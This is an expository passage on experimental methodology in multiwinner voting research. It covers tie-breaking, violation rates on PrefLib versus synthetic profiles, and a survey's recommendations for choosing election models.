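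Under PAV and CC, checking whether the winning committee is unique can take too long. In practice, Janeczko and Faliszewski suggest computing one winning committee, then solving the problem again with that committee forbidden. If the new committee has the same score, there is a tie. For sequential PAV, Phragmén and Equal Shares, a program can try every way of breaking the ties that arise, which is fast enough for up to about ten seats. Counting all the winning committees is much harder, and under all the rules they studied except AV and SAV, no fast method can approximate the number unless P = NP. This makes it hard to choose among the tied committees with equal probability, so most programs use a fixed order instead.

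Faliszewski and colleagues used the default tie-breaking method of the abcvoting software library. Another correct program that breaks ties differently could elect different committees from the same ballots under CC or Minimax. How often these rules violate axioms in an experiment therefore depends partly on the tie-breaking method, which papers should state.

### Real rankings

Caiata and colleagues repeated their tests on real rankings from PrefLib. They took every profile with five, six or seven candidates in which all voters ranked all candidates without ties, which gave 15, 19 and 22 profiles. Requiring complete rankings excludes many political elections, because voters there often rank only a few candidates. The table compares the mean violation rates, in percent, with those on the synthetic profiles:

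| Rule | 5 candidates: synthetic | PrefLib | 6 candidates: synthetic | PrefLib | 7 candidates: synthetic | PrefLib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Bloc | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| PAV | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| STV | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| SNTV | 7.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| CC | 16.4 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
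| Random committee | 21.8 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

On the synthetic profiles, k-Borda beat STV by a wide margin for every number of candidates, but on the real ones, STV did better than k-Borda with six and seven candidates. With seven candidates, STV broke the Condorcet axiom in 44 percent of the synthetic cases and 26 percent of the real ones, while k-Borda's failures of Dummett's condition rose from 4 percent to 12 percent. STV rarely failed Dummett's condition on either kind of data. SNTV performed poorly on synthetic profiles but beat Bloc on real ones with six candidates.

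These differences rest on very few violations. The percentages correspond to 22 violations for STV and 27 for k-Borda out of 1,170 checks with six candidates, and to 46 and 52 out of 1,716 with seven. The checks are not independent, because each profile appears once for every number of seats and one failure can break several axioms. Replacing one or two profiles could have put k-Borda ahead again. The percentages for five and six candidates are multiples of 1/56 and 1/90, which fits 14 and 18 profiles rather than 15 and 19. The real data therefore give a reason to doubt the ranking from synthetic data but do not establish a new one.

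The researchers trained a neural network on mixed synthetic profiles to choose committees with few violations. On the real profiles with seven candidates, its mean violation rate was 10.2 percent, much higher than the rates for k-Borda, Bloc or STV, although networks of this kind had reached 1.7 percent on synthetic profiles.

Bloc satisfied JR on every real profile. This adds little, because the ballots again had exactly k names and the 2k − m guarantee holds for real voters too.

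### What other experimenters use

The two studies belong to different traditions. In their survey of published experiments, Boehmer and colleagues sorted the elections by size into six rough types:

| Type | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Small elections | 2–30 | 2–30 |
| Political elections | 2–20 | 2,000 or more |
| Voting in institutions | 2–30 | 30–2,000 |
| Participatory budgeting | 4–200 | 200–100,000 |
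| Search for a correct ranking | At least as many as voters | Up to 50 |
| Multiwinner laboratory | 100–500 | 100–500 |

Caiata and colleagues use elections about the size of a vote in an institution such as a professional association. Faliszewski and colleagues use 100 voters and 100 candidates, which is typical of experiments on multiwinner voting. The survey, whose coauthors wrote many of the papers that use this type of election, describes it as not particularly realistic but useful, because the elections are large enough to have an interesting structure and small enough for slow rules. Researchers sometimes choose the number of candidates only to make m/k a whole number, and they often keep elections small because some problems take too long to solve on larger ones.

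The election size and model do not always suit an experiment's purpose. Experiments of the fifth type combine a few sources, such as judges or search engines, to recover a correct ranking. The Mallows model is a natural choice for these experiments, but most use impartial culture (IC), which has no correct ranking to recover.

The updated survey adds the papers from 2024 and covers 179 in total. Of these, 140 used rankings and 42 used approval ballots, with some using both. Boehmer and colleagues found that, among the papers with rankings, 59.3 percent used only synthetic data, 14.3 percent used only real data and 15.7 percent relied on IC alone, barely less than in the first edition. The share using Euclidean models had risen somewhat, to 24 percent, while the shares for IC and the Mallows model had hardly changed. Using several sources has become more common in recent years.

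Most papers with approval ballots used a single source. The survey describes this as less of a concern because that source is usually real data, which appeared in 61.9 percent of these papers. But a single real source can also mislead, because Pabulib elections differ from city to city. Boehmer and colleagues ask authors to state when they downloaded Pabulib data, since the collection keeps growing.

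Boehmer and colleagues suggest choosing models according to the aim of the experiment, and do not name a best one. To cover as many kinds of electorate as possible, they suggest adding highly structured models that resemble no real data, since these may expose rare effects. To study a particular application, they recommend models that produce elections similar to those in that application. For results that are realistic in general, they recommend the normalized Mallows model, urn models with little copying, and Euclidean models in several dimensions.

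For approval ballots, the survey favors real data together with Euclidean and resampling models, possibly in mixtures. For imitating participatory budgeting with the resampling model, it repeats Szufa and colleagues' advice to keep p at or below 0.25 and φ at or above 0.5. The survey comes with a Python package, prefsampling, that implements the common models, so two teams that name the same model can draw from the same distribution.

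Caiata and colleagues followed much of this advice. They used many models, including both single-peaked methods and the normalized Mallows model, as well as real data. But their result for Bloc and JR depends on how many top candidates each voter approves, a choice the survey leaves open. Had they let each voter approve two of the seven candidates while filling four seats, the 2k − m guarantee would no longer have applied, and a group of 13 voters could have been left without a representative.
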